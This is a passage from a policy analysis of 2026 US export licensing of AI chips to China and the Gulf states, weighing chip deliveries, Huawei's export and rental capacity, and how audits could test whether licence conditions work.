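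Almost none of the approved chips were delivered. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that none had shipped by May. According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, Kessler told Mast's committee in July that deliveries had begun but were very few. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

The approvals support the case for refusal in one respect, because licensing on this scale can add more to China's computing power than the smuggling the government is prosecuting. The approved chips were H200s and AMD's MI325Xs, each at least as fast as an H100 by the measure in American rules. If they had all arrived, they would have provided at least 880,000 H100-equivalents, more than Epoch's central estimate for two years of smuggling.

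The lack of deliveries weakens the argument that sales create dependence. Sacks himself said that China was "rejecting" the H200, according to a note in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026). The requests for 3.4 million chips suggest that Chinese companies wanted them, so the reluctance probably came from the government. This kind of leverage is unlikely to work on a country that has decided to avoid dependence.

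There have been so few deliveries that the conditions remain almost untested, and nobody yet knows whether Chinese buyers would have kept their promises about customers and model weights.

### Sales to the Gulf

The Gulf states have been much more willing buyers. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales to the UAE's G42 and to Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if it met security and reporting requirements. BIS told Congress that its agreements with the two countries impose "strong security conditions". Its annual report does not list these conditions, so outsiders cannot judge whether they cover remote access and copied models as well as the chips.

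G42 removed Huawei equipment to get Nvidia's chips, which is the best evidence that access to American technology can change a buyer's behaviour. Supporters of wide supply can fairly cite this case, but G42 made the concession while the United States was still withholding the chips. This suggests that the leverage came from a credible threat of refusal. A policy of selling to everyone would have given G42 less reason to agree.

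After delivery, the threat of losing support and future chips should be strongest while the buyer is expanding and expects the next generation of chips to be much better. Washington will have less influence over each purchase during the nine months or more in which G42 can buy freely, though it can decide not to renew the arrangement.

### What Huawei actually exports

The argument that refusal creates a rival supplier depends on what the rival can deliver. In September 2026 Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said the company could not meet demand in China and had no plan to expand abroad "in a fully-fledged way". It supplies limited volumes to a few countries he did not name, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

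Huawei was exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt, according to *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (The Straits Times, 2026), which also describes a Beijing-backed campaign to export Chinese AI technology. *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026) reported in June that the company was only considering deploying the chips there.

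Huawei has moved faster with rental. On November 30 its cloud division opened clusters of Ascend 950 chips to customers outside China, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). A foreign company that cannot get American chips can now rent Chinese ones, although the launch does not show how much capacity is available. Rental also lets Huawei keep control of scarce hardware and move it back to domestic customers if necessary.

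An Ascend 950 performs about one quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, roughly half as many as an H200. Huawei aimed to make about 750,000 950PRs, a version of the chip, in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). That output would equal about 380,000 H100s in raw speed. The H200 and MI325X licences therefore covered more than twice the computing power of Huawei's planned output of its main chip that year.

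In China, American controls have helped Huawei find customers. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to grow by 60% in 2026, to about $12 billion, while Huang put Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market at zero. Some of this shift would have happened anyway because Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

Selling Nvidia's chips to Chinese companies could even help Huawei outside China in the short run. Xu said that domestic demand absorbs everything Huawei makes. If Chinese companies received 880,000 American chips, Huawei could export some of its own to countries that Washington had refused to supply. The effect might reverse over a longer period, because losing sales at home would leave Huawei with less money to expand.

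### Where the positions part

Opponents of sales and supporters of conditions disagree most about whether the government would notice a breach. A random audit of licensed buyers could give both sides the same evidence. If inspectors chose 100 data centres at random, required signed answers from every chip, and found none missing, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of such buyers were diverting chips, since (1 − 0.03)¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05. That should make an opponent of sales to Malaysia reconsider. If ten of the 100 had missing chips and still received new ones, a supporter of conditions would have to admit that the conditions were not working.

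Such an audit would not settle the argument about remote access or copied models, because opponents would want evidence that operators had found hidden users and cut them off. Even that evidence might not be enough for sales to China. Mast and Warren object to the Chinese military benefiting at all, and it could benefit through a licensed buyer that follows every rule.

Supporters and opponents of wide supply disagree mainly about Huawei's capacity. Its main manufacturer, SMIC, aims to increase production of advanced chips fivefold over two years. If Huawei then sells large numbers of chips to countries that the United States has refused to supply, and those countries can train competitive models on them, the United States will have lost influence by refusing, without stopping the technology from spreading. If Huawei's exports remain small even after it can satisfy demand in China, the threat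 of a rival supplier will look exaggerated.

Supporters of wide supply also need a case in which dependence restrained a buyer after delivery. The Gulf could provide good evidence for their position if G42 or Humain turned down a profitable Chinese customer for fear of losing American support. But if either company passed on restricted technology and Washington kept supplying that company to protect the alliance or the sales, that would be good evidence against their position.
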